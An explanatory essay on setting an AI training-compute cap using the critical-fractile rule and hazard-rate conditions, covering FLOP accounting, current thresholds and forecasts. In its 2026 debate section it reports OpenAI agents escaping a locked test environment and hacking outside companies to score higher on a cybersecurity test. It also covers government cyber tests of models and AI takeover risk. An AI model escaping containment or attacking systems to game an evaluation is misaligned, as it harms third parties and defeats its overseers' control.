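# Setting a training-compute cap when the costs of too low and too high differ: the critical-fractile rule

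## What a training-compute cap is and why its level is uncertain

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. It is meant to stop developers from building a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because nobody can control it. The rule must specify a number, but nobody knows the right one. A cap that is too low rules out useful, harmless models, while a cap that is too high lets someone build a dangerous one.

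These two mistakes may not be equally harmful. The critical-fractile rule, which businesses have long used to decide how much stock to hold when they cannot predict demand, converts the difference in harm into a recommended level. Published proposals for compute caps give qualitative arguments for caution and then a number. Applying the rule to compute therefore extends established results rather than summarizing those proposals.

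### Counting compute

Developers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. The European Union's AI Act defines the term slightly more widely, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). The totals for large models run to 25 digits or more, so people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24 for a one followed by 24 zeros.

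A training-compute cap limits the total number of operations, measured in FLOP, rather than chip speed, measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total to the distance a car travels. A few chips running for years can therefore count the same as many chips running for days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has drafted an example treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. At the same rate, a thousand chips would need about twelve days.

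There is no agreed standard for which operations count as training. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and later refinements such as fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. The AI Act's definition also includes fine-tuning and the computation a developer spends on generating artificial training data. A cap needs a similarly broad definition or a second limit on training after pre-training. Otherwise a developer could stop pre-training just under the cap and continue training under another name. MIRI sets a separate, lower limit for this later training.

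### Why compute and not capability

A model's capabilities are what make it dangerous, and MIRI would ideally limit those directly. But a developer finds out what a model can do only by training and testing it, and by then the dangerous model exists and may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. EU law already relies on this. Pinsent Masons point out that the recitals of the AI Act assume a company will know it is going to cross the Act's threshold before it finishes the model, because training takes so much planning. Outsiders can also check the compute figure by monitoring the chips. Because large runs cost millions of dollars, a high limit does not affect universities and small companies.

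Training compute tracks a model's capability only roughly. Under established "scaling laws", a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute, data and model size grow together, but practical abilities improve less predictably. During the development of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, small versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying skill grows gradually. They may be right, but many uses, like arithmetic, require a fully correct answer. Either way, someone setting a cap cannot tell from the smooth curve of prediction error at what point a model will become able to, for example, carry out AI research unaided.

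Two models trained with the same compute can also differ widely in capability. Better data and better algorithms yield more capability per operation, and the algorithms improve every year. Developers can make a model more capable after pre-training, or by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. Scaling laws hold for a fixed method and a fixed quality of data, so they are of limited help in forecasting while both keep changing. MIRI says nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher, or a model with any other notable dangerous capability.

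### Caps and reporting thresholds

Some laws already use FLOP figures to classify models or decide which developers are covered, but not to cap training compute. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The developer may contest that classification, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission can amend the figure as technology changes. In California, a 2025 law known as SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, send the state summaries of their risk assessments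 and report serious safety incidents, or face civil penalties, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

Both figures are reporting thresholds, above which a developer must report, test or register a model but may still train it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds this way, as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

Errors in a reporting threshold do fairly little harm and are much easier to correct than errors in a cap. If the threshold is too low, the developers of some harmless models fill in forms and answer questions. If it is too high, regulators overlook some models that deserved attention, which could be serious, but they can lower the threshold once they notice. If a cap is too low, developers never build the forbidden models, so nobody can test whether they would have been safe. If it is too high, the first sign of the error may be a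 dangerous model. Legislators chose the 10^25 and 10^26 figures in current law for a different purpose, so those figures are poor guides to where a ban should start.

MIRI's draft agreement has both an oversight threshold and a cap. It requires developers to declare training runs above 10^22 FLOP, obtain approval and accept monitoring, and it bans runs starting at 10^24 FLOP.

### Danger onset and the two errors

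The right level for a cap depends on an unknown quantity, *danger onset* (D), which is the smallest amount of training compute at which a model built with the methods available at the time would pose the danger the cap is meant to prevent. We use the smallest amount because a cap has to hold against the most skilful developer, who gets the most out of each operation. D falls as methods improve.

A cap below danger onset is an *undershoot*. If danger begins at 10^28 FLOP and the cap is 10^26, the world forgoes the safe models in between and whatever they would have contributed to medicine, science or ordinary work. A cap above danger onset is an *overshoot*. If danger begins at 10^26 and the cap is 10^28, developers may lawfully build dangerous models. MIRI describes an undershoot as leaving "a huge amount of value on the table" and an overshoot as "very dangerous", but gives no figures for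 either.

Both examples miss by a factor of a hundred, and factors are the natural way to measure such errors. The base-10 logarithm of a number, written log10, is the power ten must be raised to to get that number, so log10 of 10^26 is 26. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 on this scale. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half.

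Someone who does not know at what level of compute danger begins can still have reasons to think some levels more likely than others. A probability distribution represents this by spreading a total of 100% over the possible levels. The 10th percentile of that distribution is the level with a 10% chance that danger begins below it and a 90% chance that danger begins above it.

This example, which is illustrative and not a forecast, assumes that log10 of danger onset in FLOP follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at 28 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve. About two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre, here between 10^26.5 and 10^29.5 FLOP. The percentiles can be calculated from the centre and standard deviation.

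| Percentile | log10 of danger onset | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 25.5 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10th | 26.1 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 25th | 27.0 | 10^27 FLOP |
| 50th | 28.0 | 10^28 FLOP |
| 90th | 29.9 | 8 × 10^29 FLOP |

A legislator who held these beliefs and set the cap at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would accept a 10% chance of an overshoot. Raising the cap to 10^28 FLOP would increase that chance to 50%. If the frontier, the training compute of the largest models at the time, is 10^27 FLOP, about a quarter of the probability lies at levels that developers have already reached. Evidence on whether today's largest models are dangerous should therefore change the curve.

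Percentiles have a practical advantage over averages here because the 50th percentile is the same amount of compute whether one works in FLOP or in logarithms, while the average changes. In this example the average of the logarithms is 28, which corresponds to 10^28 FLOP, but the average in plain FLOP is about 4 × 10^30, nearly four hundred times higher, because a few enormous values dominate it. A cap at that level would be above the 95th percentile and almost certainly too high.

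### The debate in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, many of the people who build the largest models publicly asked for ways to slow down. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said afterwards that the pace of development might have to give society time to adapt. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, and the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. They asked Washington to support international work on the technical means and institutions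 for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI, but did not propose a level at which to use them.

OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. But as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not name the first limit or anyone to enforce it.

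They also preferred a different measure from compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity reflects gains from better algorithms, which a FLOP count does not, but it also misses some gains. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, mainly because of improvements after pre-training.

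Other proposals restrict how companies use compute or capable models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests making companies reserve minimum shares of their compute for serving outside customers and for published safety work, or limiting how capable a model they may use to automate AI research.

People still disagree widely about how much to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for legislated speed limits but called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate.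 In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough and the driver has to stop.

MIRI uses almost the same picture to defend a low cap. It is a good argument for braking, but it doesn't determine the cap's level. How early the driver should stop depends on where the edge might be and how much worse it is to go over than to stop too soon. For a compute cap, these correspond to the probability distribution over the compute level at which danger begins, and the relative costs of setting the cap too high or too low. Where should the cap be set when the onset of danger is uncertain and the two costs differ greatly?

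## Deriving the rule, and the kinds of loss it fits

A newspaper seller faces a simpler version of the same problem. The seller must order the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one, and unsold copies are worthless by evening. Suppose a copy costs the seller 80 cents and sells for a dollar. Ordering one copy too few then costs 20 cents in lost profit, and ordering one too many costs 80 cents. Because a surplus copy costs four times as much as a missing one, the seller should order fewer copies than the average demand. Under the critical-fractile rule, the order should equal the 20th percentile of demand. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 copies and a standard deviation of 20, that is about 83 copies.

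In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth used this kind of reasoning to work out how much cash a bank should hold against unpredictable withdrawals. The modern treatment goes back to *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), which Arrow, Harris and Marschak wrote at a RAND Corporation logistics conference and meant for government agencies as well as businesses. Some earlier writers on inventories had picked an acceptable chance of running out. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that any such choice implies a view of how much damage running out would do, so they stated the damage openly and derived the probability from it. The same criticism applies to a legislator who proposes to accept a 1% risk of a dangerous model without saying what would be lost under a lower cap.

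The compute cap corresponds to the seller's stock, and the compute level at which danger begins corresponds to demand. Setting the cap too low is like running out of papers, and setting it too high is like having papers left over, except that the excess compute is dangerous and not merely worthless.

One weakness of the comparison is that a seller orders every day, so losses average out, while a government may set a cap only a few times and may not survive a bad error. Minimizing the average loss therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on repetition. Arrow and colleagues rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. If a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest average. The costs in the rule have to be numbers of this kind.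 If a catastrophe is worse than its dollar cost alone would imply, the cost of an overshoot must include the difference.

### From two costs to a percentile

Let C be the cap and D the training compute at which danger begins, both as base-10 logarithms of FLOP, so that one unit is a tenfold difference. F(C) is the probability that danger begins below the cap. Each unit of undershoot (C below D) costs k_u, and each unit of overshoot (C above D) costs k_o. The cost ratio R is k_o/k_u.

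Suppose we raise the cap slightly. With probability 1 − F(C), danger begins above the cap, so the extra compute is safe and reduces the loss by k_u per unit. With probability F(C), danger begins below the cap, so the extra compute enlarges the overshoot and increases the loss by k_o per unit. Danger might also begin within the added interval, but the chance of that and the resulting overshoot are both tiny, so we can ignore this case.

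Raising the cap is worthwhile as long as k_u(1 − F(C)) is larger than k_o F(C). As the cap goes up, F(C) grows, so the expected saving shrinks and the expected cost rises. At the best cap, C*, the two are equal:

k_o F(C*) = k_u (1 − F(C*))

Solving for F(C*) gives

F(C*) = k_u / (k_u + k_o) = 1 / (1 + R)

The best cap is therefore the level with probability 1/(1 + R) of danger beginning below it. This probability is the critical fractile.

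| Cost ratio R | Critical fractile | Percentile of danger onset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50th |
| 3 | 1/4 | 25th |
| 9 | 1/10 | 10th |
| 99 | 1/100 | 1st |
| 999 | 1/1000 | 0.1th |

If the two errors are equally bad, the cap belongs at the median. If a step of overshoot is nine times as bad as a step of undershoot, the cap belongs at the 10th percentile, which is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the illustrative curve centred at 10^28. The calculations for this curve extend the work of Arrow and colleagues, who wrote about stocks of goods.

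No other part of the curve affects the best cap. Suppose a legislator first thinks there is a 20% chance that danger begins around 10^30 FLOP, then decides that around 10^35 is more likely. The best cap for R = 9 stays the same, because a small change to the cap near 10^26 has the same effects in either case. The drawback is that, when the cost ratio is high, the best cap depends entirely on the lower tail of the curve, where there is the least evidence.

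### Measuring both errors on one scale

The derivation assumed that each further step of error adds the same loss. The rule also holds for some losses that don't meet this assumption, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) identifies exactly which, crediting the result to Thomson and Saerens. The result concerns a forecaster who must name a single number x for an unknown quantity y and incurs a penalty S(x, y) for being wrong. Here, x is the compute cap and y is danger onset.

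Take a penalty that is zero for a perfect forecast and changes continuously as the forecast changes, with no sudden bends except where forecast and outcome meet. Let α be a fraction between 0 and 1, such as 0.1 for the 10th percentile. The α-percentile is the best forecast for every probability distribution on a bounded range if, and only if, the penalty has the form

S(x, y) = (1(x ≥ y) − α)(g(x) − g(y))

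The term 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 if x ≥ y and 0 otherwise, and g can be any function that never decreases. An overshoot therefore costs (1 − α) times the distance between the cap and the danger onset, measured by g, and an undershoot costs α times that distance. The cost ratio R is (1 − α)/α, so α = 1/(1 + R).

Both errors must be measured on the same scale. The scale can stretch or compress compute in any way, provided it does so equally for undershoots and overshoots. Suppose the benefits of larger models diminish, so that each tenfold step of undershoot adds half as much loss as the one before, while each tenfold step of overshoot adds a constant loss. R then doubles with every step. Balancing the two sides still gives the best cap, but no single percentile is right for all curves.

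The form also implies that the cost of raising the cap slightly does not depend on how far the cap is from the point where danger begins. Moving the cap from 10^27 to 10^27.1 must do as much harm if danger began at 10^26.9 as if it began at 10^22. This is the condition to check before using the rule.

The words "for every probability distribution" matter because, with a single fixed curve, almost any loss puts the cap at some percentile. The special form guarantees that the percentile stays the same when the curve changes. Two people who agree about the costs but disagree about where danger begins can therefore use the same percentile, and a regulator can keep it when new evidence arrives. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) illustrates the approach with the Bank of England's inflation forecasts and with predictions of wind energy, where overestimates and underestimates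 can have different costs.

The percentile rule does not apply when losses grow with the square of the error. Suppose both losses grow this way, and an overshoot causes 99 times the loss of an undershoot of equal size. The best cap on the illustrative curve is then about 10^25.4 FLOP, compared with 10^24.5 under the percentile rule with R = 99. The best cap is higher because a low cap risks very large undershoots, and squaring makes the losses from those especially large. Finding the best cap in such cases often requires a computer. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1994) gives exact formulas for two leading cases and develops numerical methods for more complicated ones.

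Measuring error as a percentage of danger onset also distorts the cap, because a miss of a given size in FLOP then counts for more when danger begins early. Gneiting shows that the best forecast under this measure is a percentile of a different curve, which gives extra weight to low outcomes. For the illustrative curve, this moves the centre from 10^28 down to about 10^22.8 FLOP and lowers every cap by the same factor. He warns that businesses that judge forecasts by percentage error encourage forecasts that are far too low.

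#### FLOP or tenfold steps

The common scale could be plain FLOP or its logarithm. For a given cost ratio, the choice doesn't change the cap, because each percentile corresponds to the same amount of compute on both scales. But it can change the cost ratio someone arrives at.

Suppose an adviser judges that setting the cap ten times too high is nine times as bad as setting it ten times too low. Measured in tenfold steps, each error is one unit, so R is 9 and the cap belongs at the 10th percentile. Measured in FLOP, the two errors differ in size. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the overshoot is 9 × 10^26 FLOP if danger begins at 10^26, and the undershoot is 9 × 10^27 FLOP if danger begins at 10^28. The overshoot is a tenth the size but does nine times the harm, so its harm per FLOP is 90 times as high. R is then 90, which puts the cap near the 1st percentile. On the illustrative curve, this lowers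 the cap from 10^26.1 to 10^24.6 FLOP, a factor of about thirty.

Both scales fit the adviser's judgement about one pair of errors, but they give different losses for errors of other sizes. In plain FLOP, an overshoot can never be larger than the cap itself, so a cap a thousand times too high is hardly worse than one ten times too high. On the same scale, an undershoot by a factor of a thousand is 111 times as bad as one by a factor of ten. In tenfold steps, an error of a factor of a thousand in either direction is three times as bad as an error of a factor of ten. The logarithmic scale seems the better default because progress in AI has tended to come with multiples of compute, but choosing it is still an assumption.

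Estimating R for a small change at the proposed cap avoids most of the problem. Raising a cap by 1% is the same physical change whatever the units, so the units cancel out of the ratio.

### A catastrophe with a fixed cost

The percentile rule fails when even a slight overshoot causes a large loss. If an AI system escaped human control and permanently took power, for example, the loss might be the same whether the cap had been slightly or far too high. Suppose this loss is a fixed amount L. The loss then jumps from zero to L at danger onset, which violates the continuity condition in Gneiting's account.

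Uncertainty about the threshold makes the problem manageable because the expected loss then rises gradually instead of jumping. *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, a post on the economics blog Pannell Discussions, gives the example of an ecosystem that collapses once some variable crosses a critical value. If a manager knows that the value is 0.5, letting the variable rise from 0.49 to 0.51 makes collapse certain. If 0.5 is only a very uncertain best guess, the same rise adds about four percentage points to the chance of collapse.

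For the cap, the steepness of this slope is the probability density f(C), the chance per unit of compute that danger begins just at C. Let b(C) be the benefit of one more unit of safe compute. Raising the cap a little brings this benefit if danger has not yet begun, which has probability 1 − F(C). It triggers the catastrophe if danger begins in the small added interval. The derivation of the percentile rule could ignore that interval because the resulting overshoot was tiny. Here the interval is the only source of cost, since a cap already above danger onset has incurred the whole of L and raising it further adds nothing. The two sides balance when

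b(C)(1 − F(C)) = L · f(C)

or, after dividing both sides by L and by 1 − F(C),

f(C) / (1 − F(C)) = b(C) / L

The left-hand side is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of further compute that danger begins at this level, given that it has not begun at a lower one. If one more tenfold increase in compute brings 1 unit of benefit and the catastrophe does 100 units of harm, the cap should rise only until the hazard rate reaches 1% per tenfold increase.

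Arrow and colleagues already allowed for lump sums in their penalty for running out of stock, which had a fixed part and a part that grew with each missing unit. When only the fixed part applies, and their other simplifying assumptions hold, the best stock depends on the density of demand and not on a percentile. In one of their examples, where demand is roughly normal, a fixed penalty of 100 times the marginal cost of stock corresponds to a 0.3% chance of running out, and a penalty of ten times the marginal cost corresponds to 5%. Their lump sum falls on having too little, while the compute cap's falls on having too much. The hazard rate does not appear in their case because a shop pays for its stock whether or not customers come, whereas the benefit of extra compute depends on danger not having begun.

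They also found that one stock level can fit many combinations of penalties. A 0.1% chance of running out is right for a fixed penalty of 228 times the marginal cost, for a per-unit penalty of 740 times that cost, and for a range of mixtures of the two. So someone who knows only the level a planner chose cannot tell which kind of loss the planner had in mind.

Suppose each tenfold step in compute is worth 1 and L is 100, so that a catastrophe cancels the benefit of a hundred such steps. On the illustrative curve, the hazard rate reaches 1% per step at about 10^24.2 FLOP, which is therefore the cap. The chance that danger begins below it is about 0.5%. The percentile rule with R = 99 gives a cap of 10^24.5 FLOP and a chance of 1%, so the lump-sum cap is lower by a factor of a little over two. With L = 10 the lump-sum cap would be about 10^25.8 FLOP, and with L = 1,000 about 10^23.0.

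The caps for L = 100 and R = 99 are close because, under the percentile rule, overshooting by one full step causes a loss of 99, nearly the same as the lump sum. Smaller overshoots cause smaller losses. When danger begins below a cap of 10^24.5 on this curve, it begins half a step below on average, so the average loss is about 50 under the percentile rule and 100 under the lump sum.

If a cap has to guard against both kinds of loss, the condition combines them: b(C)(1 − F(C)) = k_o F(C) + L · f(C). When each step of overshoot adds a loss of 99 and any overshoot also brings a fixed loss of 100, the cap falls to about 10^23.9.

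### When the hazard rate falls

The hazard-rate condition identifies the best cap only if the hazard rate is rising where it meets b/L. Each further step is then worth its risk up to that point but not beyond it. If the hazard rate is falling there, steps just below the crossing point are too risky and steps just above it are worth taking, so the crossing point is the worst nearby place to stop. The best policy is then either the lowest possible cap or no cap at all.

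The hazard rate of a normal curve on the log scale always rises. So does that of any curve that gives every tenfold step the same probability up to some maximum. If the hazard rate is instead constant per tenfold step, every increase is worth the risk when the rate is below b/L, and none is when it is above.

A falling hazard rate is a realistic possibility for AI. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the illustrative curve and 50% to the view that no amount of compute makes current methods dangerous. Each safe step beyond the middle of the curve then makes the second view more likely, and the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. With L = 100, the hazard rate crosses 1% per step twice, rising at about 10^24.6 FLOP and falling at about 10^31.8 FLOP.

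The crossing at 10^24.6 FLOP is a local optimum, but beyond 10^31.8 each further step has a positive expected net benefit, so removing the cap could in theory be better than setting it at either point. However, this person would first have to accept an almost 50% chance of losing 100. The benefits of the additional steps would make up for that only at about 10^120 FLOP, which no computer will ever reach, so in practice the best cap is 10^24.6. A falling hazard rate is therefore not enough to justify removing a cap. The total expected benefit of going further must also exceed the total expected loss over a range of compute that developers could actually use.

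### The economics of unknown thresholds

Economists have studied this kind of problem since 1976, when Murray Kemp asked how to eat a cake of unknown size. The cake stood for a natural resource, such as a mineral deposit, whose total amount is unknown. Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, restated the problem in terms of the hazard rate. Under the best plan, consumption eventually slows if the hazard rate rises with the amount already used, stays level if the rate is constant, and eventually speeds up if it falls. Kumar considers a falling hazard rate unrealistic for a resource that must be finite. Danger may have no finite onset, however, because current methods might never produce a dangerous model.

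Later work turned to environmental catastrophes. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, a catastrophe depends on chance events, such as weather that sets off a disease outbreak, and can strike even if nobody changes anything. In the second, which they call ignorance uncertainty, a fixed threshold exists but people do not know where it is. Danger onset for a given set of training methods is uncertain in the second way.

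With a fixed threshold, only moves into untried territory are risky. Tsur and Zemel show that this creates a range of positions where the best policy is to stay put. Going further is not worth the risk, and going back adds no safety because the current position has already proved safe.

This matters for a cap below the training compute of the largest existing models. Suppose the frontier is at 10^27 FLOP and the absence of a catastrophe proves that everything up to that level is safe. On the illustrative curve, the hazard rate at 10^27 is about 28% per tenfold step, far above the 1% that L = 100 allows. Further growth would be worthwhile only if the loss from a catastrophe were less than the benefit of about three and a half such steps. With L = 100, the best cap would therefore be the frontier, and there would be no reason to go back to 10^24.2.

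The argument depends on the assumption that crossing the threshold has immediate, visible effects. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, criticize earlier work for assuming this, since a disaster may be under way before anyone notices. That possibility could justify a cap below the frontier. When there is no delay, their stopping condition has the same structure as the lump-sum rule, with the marginal benefit equal to the hazard rate times the damage. They also assume that the hazard rate never falls, which rules out the case where the crossing point is the worst place to stop.

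Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, added a threshold to a standard model of the economy and the climate. They assumed that the tipping point was equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest reached so far and an upper bound of 4.27°C. Each safe increase narrows the range where the threshold could be, so the next increase of the same size is more likely to cross it. For a small further rise, the chance of tipping works out to 31% per degree at 1°C of warming and 79% per degree at 3°C. Possible tipping points raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% in their main runs. In a later version of the study, *Watch Your Step* (2014), possible tipping points lowered the best peak temperature by up to half a degree.

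Their model also shows why treating the loss as a lump sum can be too simple. They compared a tipping point that makes temperature more sensitive to carbon dioxide with one that weakens the forests, soils and oceans that absorb it. Crossing the temperature threshold does much more damage when the atmosphere already holds a lot of carbon dioxide, whereas weaker absorption does serious damage even when the threshold comes early. AI raises the same question of how much the damage depends on how far developers have gone when danger begins.

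### Which loss fits which AI harm

Published work on compute caps has not settled which loss to use for AI, and the economic literature can only suggest what to look for. Tsur and Zemel (2021), in *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, classify catastrophes by what triggers them, how the system behaves afterwards, and what form the damage takes. The last two seem the most useful for that choice.

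**Loss of control.** A lump sum is the natural starting point for modeling the loss if an AI system permanently takes power from people, because once people have lost everything, a larger overshoot cannot make the loss much worse. MIRI's case for a very low cap is mainly about harms of this kind.

Two considerations suggest that the probability of catastrophe climbs over some range of compute above danger onset and then levels off, so the full loss probably does not arrive right at onset. First, a system that is barely capable of escaping control may fail or get caught, while a much more capable one probably would not. Second, danger onset is the level at which the most skilful developer could build a dangerous model, and more developers could build one as the cap rises further above that level.

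If the expected loss rises evenly to L over w tenfold steps and then stays constant, raising the cap only adds to the loss when danger began within the last w steps. The condition for the best cap becomes

b(C)(1 − F(C)) = (L/w) · [F(C) − F(C − w)]

If w is close to zero, this becomes the hazard-rate condition. If w is so large that danger almost certainly does not begin more than w steps below the cap, it becomes the percentile rule with R = L/(w·b). The lump sum and the percentile rule are therefore limiting cases of the same condition, and how fast danger grows after onset determines which is the better approximation.

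**Misuse.** Criminals who use AI for fraud or to break into computers cause many separate losses. A more capable model makes attacks more damaging and lets more people carry them out, so total losses should grow with the size of the overshoot, which favours the percentile rule. But the growth may not be steady. Early attacks could lead governments to lower the cap, which would limit the damage unless developers had already published the dangerous models for download. An engineered pandemic is also misuse, but a single release of the pathogen could kill a large share of humanity, so a lump-sum or steeply rising loss fits it better.

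**Accelerating harm.** Damage might also more than double when the overshoot doubles, for instance if attacks at first affect single companies and later disable whole countries' infrastructure. In that case, neither the percentile rule nor the hazard-rate condition is exact.

The table compares these possibilities on the illustrative curve. In every row, each tenfold step of undershoot costs 1.

| Cost of an overshoot | Best cap | Chance that danger begins below it |
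|---|---|---|
| 100 at once, however small the overshoot | 10^24.2 FLOP | 0.5% |
| 99 for each step | 10^24.5 FLOP | 1.0% |
| 99 at one step, growing with the square of the overshoot | 10^24.5 FLOP | 1.0% |
| Rising evenly to 100 at one step, then constant | 10^24.6 FLOP | 1.2% |
| Rising evenly to 100 at three steps, then constant | 10^25.2 FLOP | 2.9% |

The losses assumed in the first four rows differ widely for small and large overshoots but are nearly the same for an overshoot of one tenfold step, and the caps in those rows differ by less than a factor of three. In the last row, the loss from an overshoot of one step is only 33, and the cap is about four times the highest of the others.

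For a curve like this one, the percentile rule is a reasonable approximation even for loss of control, provided that R reflects the harm from a cap about ten times too high. The rule will be somewhat too permissive if the whole loss arrives at once. With a much narrower curve, typical overshoots would be smaller and the rule would be too permissive by a wider margin, so anyone confident about where danger begins should use the hazard-rate condition for sudden, irreversible harms.

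## Estimating how much compute it takes to reach danger

The percentile rule and the hazard-rate condition both need a probability curve for the amount of training compute at which AI becomes dangerous. Drawing that curve requires first specifying the danger. Helping a criminal break into a company's network may take far less compute than building a superintelligence, so each danger needs its own curve.

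### Choosing the harm

MIRI aims its draft agreement at superintelligence. It hopes that a superintelligence would have to be more capable than any existing model, but it isn't sure by how much. MIRI notes that someone mainly worried about job losses would choose differently, because even small improvements on today's models could have a large effect on employment. For that person, danger begins at about the present frontier, and the cap has to be low enough that nobody trains a better model.

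Automated AI research will probably come before superintelligence and could lead to it. A model that can do the work of an AI company's research staff could find better training methods, which would lower the compute needed for superintelligence, possibly to below the cap. A legislator who fears loss of control should therefore consider placing danger onset at the compute needed to train an automated researcher. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a 60% chance within three years. Researchers already rely heavily on coding agents. OpenAI researchers' use of them, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from the nonprofit research institute Epoch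 AI.

For cyberattacks, danger may already have begun. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. This standard could define when danger begins for cyberattacks, and there is now some evidence on whether models meet it.

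The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI considers the results consistent with a "Critical" rating for both models.

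AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off and no active defenders, and a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than intended. Someone who counts a model as dangerous only if the public can misuse it might therefore place the onset of danger at a higher level of compute. But safeguards offer little protection once a developer releases a model for download, because users can remove them. Epoch AI finds that downloadable models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by only six to seven months.

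If the training compute at which models become dangerous for cyberattacks is already below the frontier, a cap at the frontier is too high for that harm. A lower cap would only partly help, because people would still have the existing models, which MIRI's draft explicitly lets them keep using. The evidence for biological and chemical weapons is less direct. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun saying they cannot rule out that their models substantially help novices.

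A cap that has to prevent several harms needs a separate curve and cost for each. Merging the harms into a single onset would give a network break-in the same weight as the permanent loss of human control. The calculations below are about loss of control.

### Forecasts of the compute required

Forecasters have mostly estimated compute as a step towards predicting when powerful AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. It compared training with the processes that produced human intelligence. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in its first thirty years (about a billion seconds). The nervous systems of all our ancestors performed roughly 10^41 over the course of evolution. Cotra also made several estimates for training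 a neural network comparable to the brain, which fell between these extremes. The weighted combination had a median of roughly 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and a median arrival date of 2050.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model set the requirement in the same way, at about 10^36 FLOP, and added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. Its predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, was 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected, and newer data moves the model's prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later Epoch AI model that sets the requirement in the same way, gives 2034. These corrections concern how fast developers are approaching the requirement, not its size, which nobody has been able to check.

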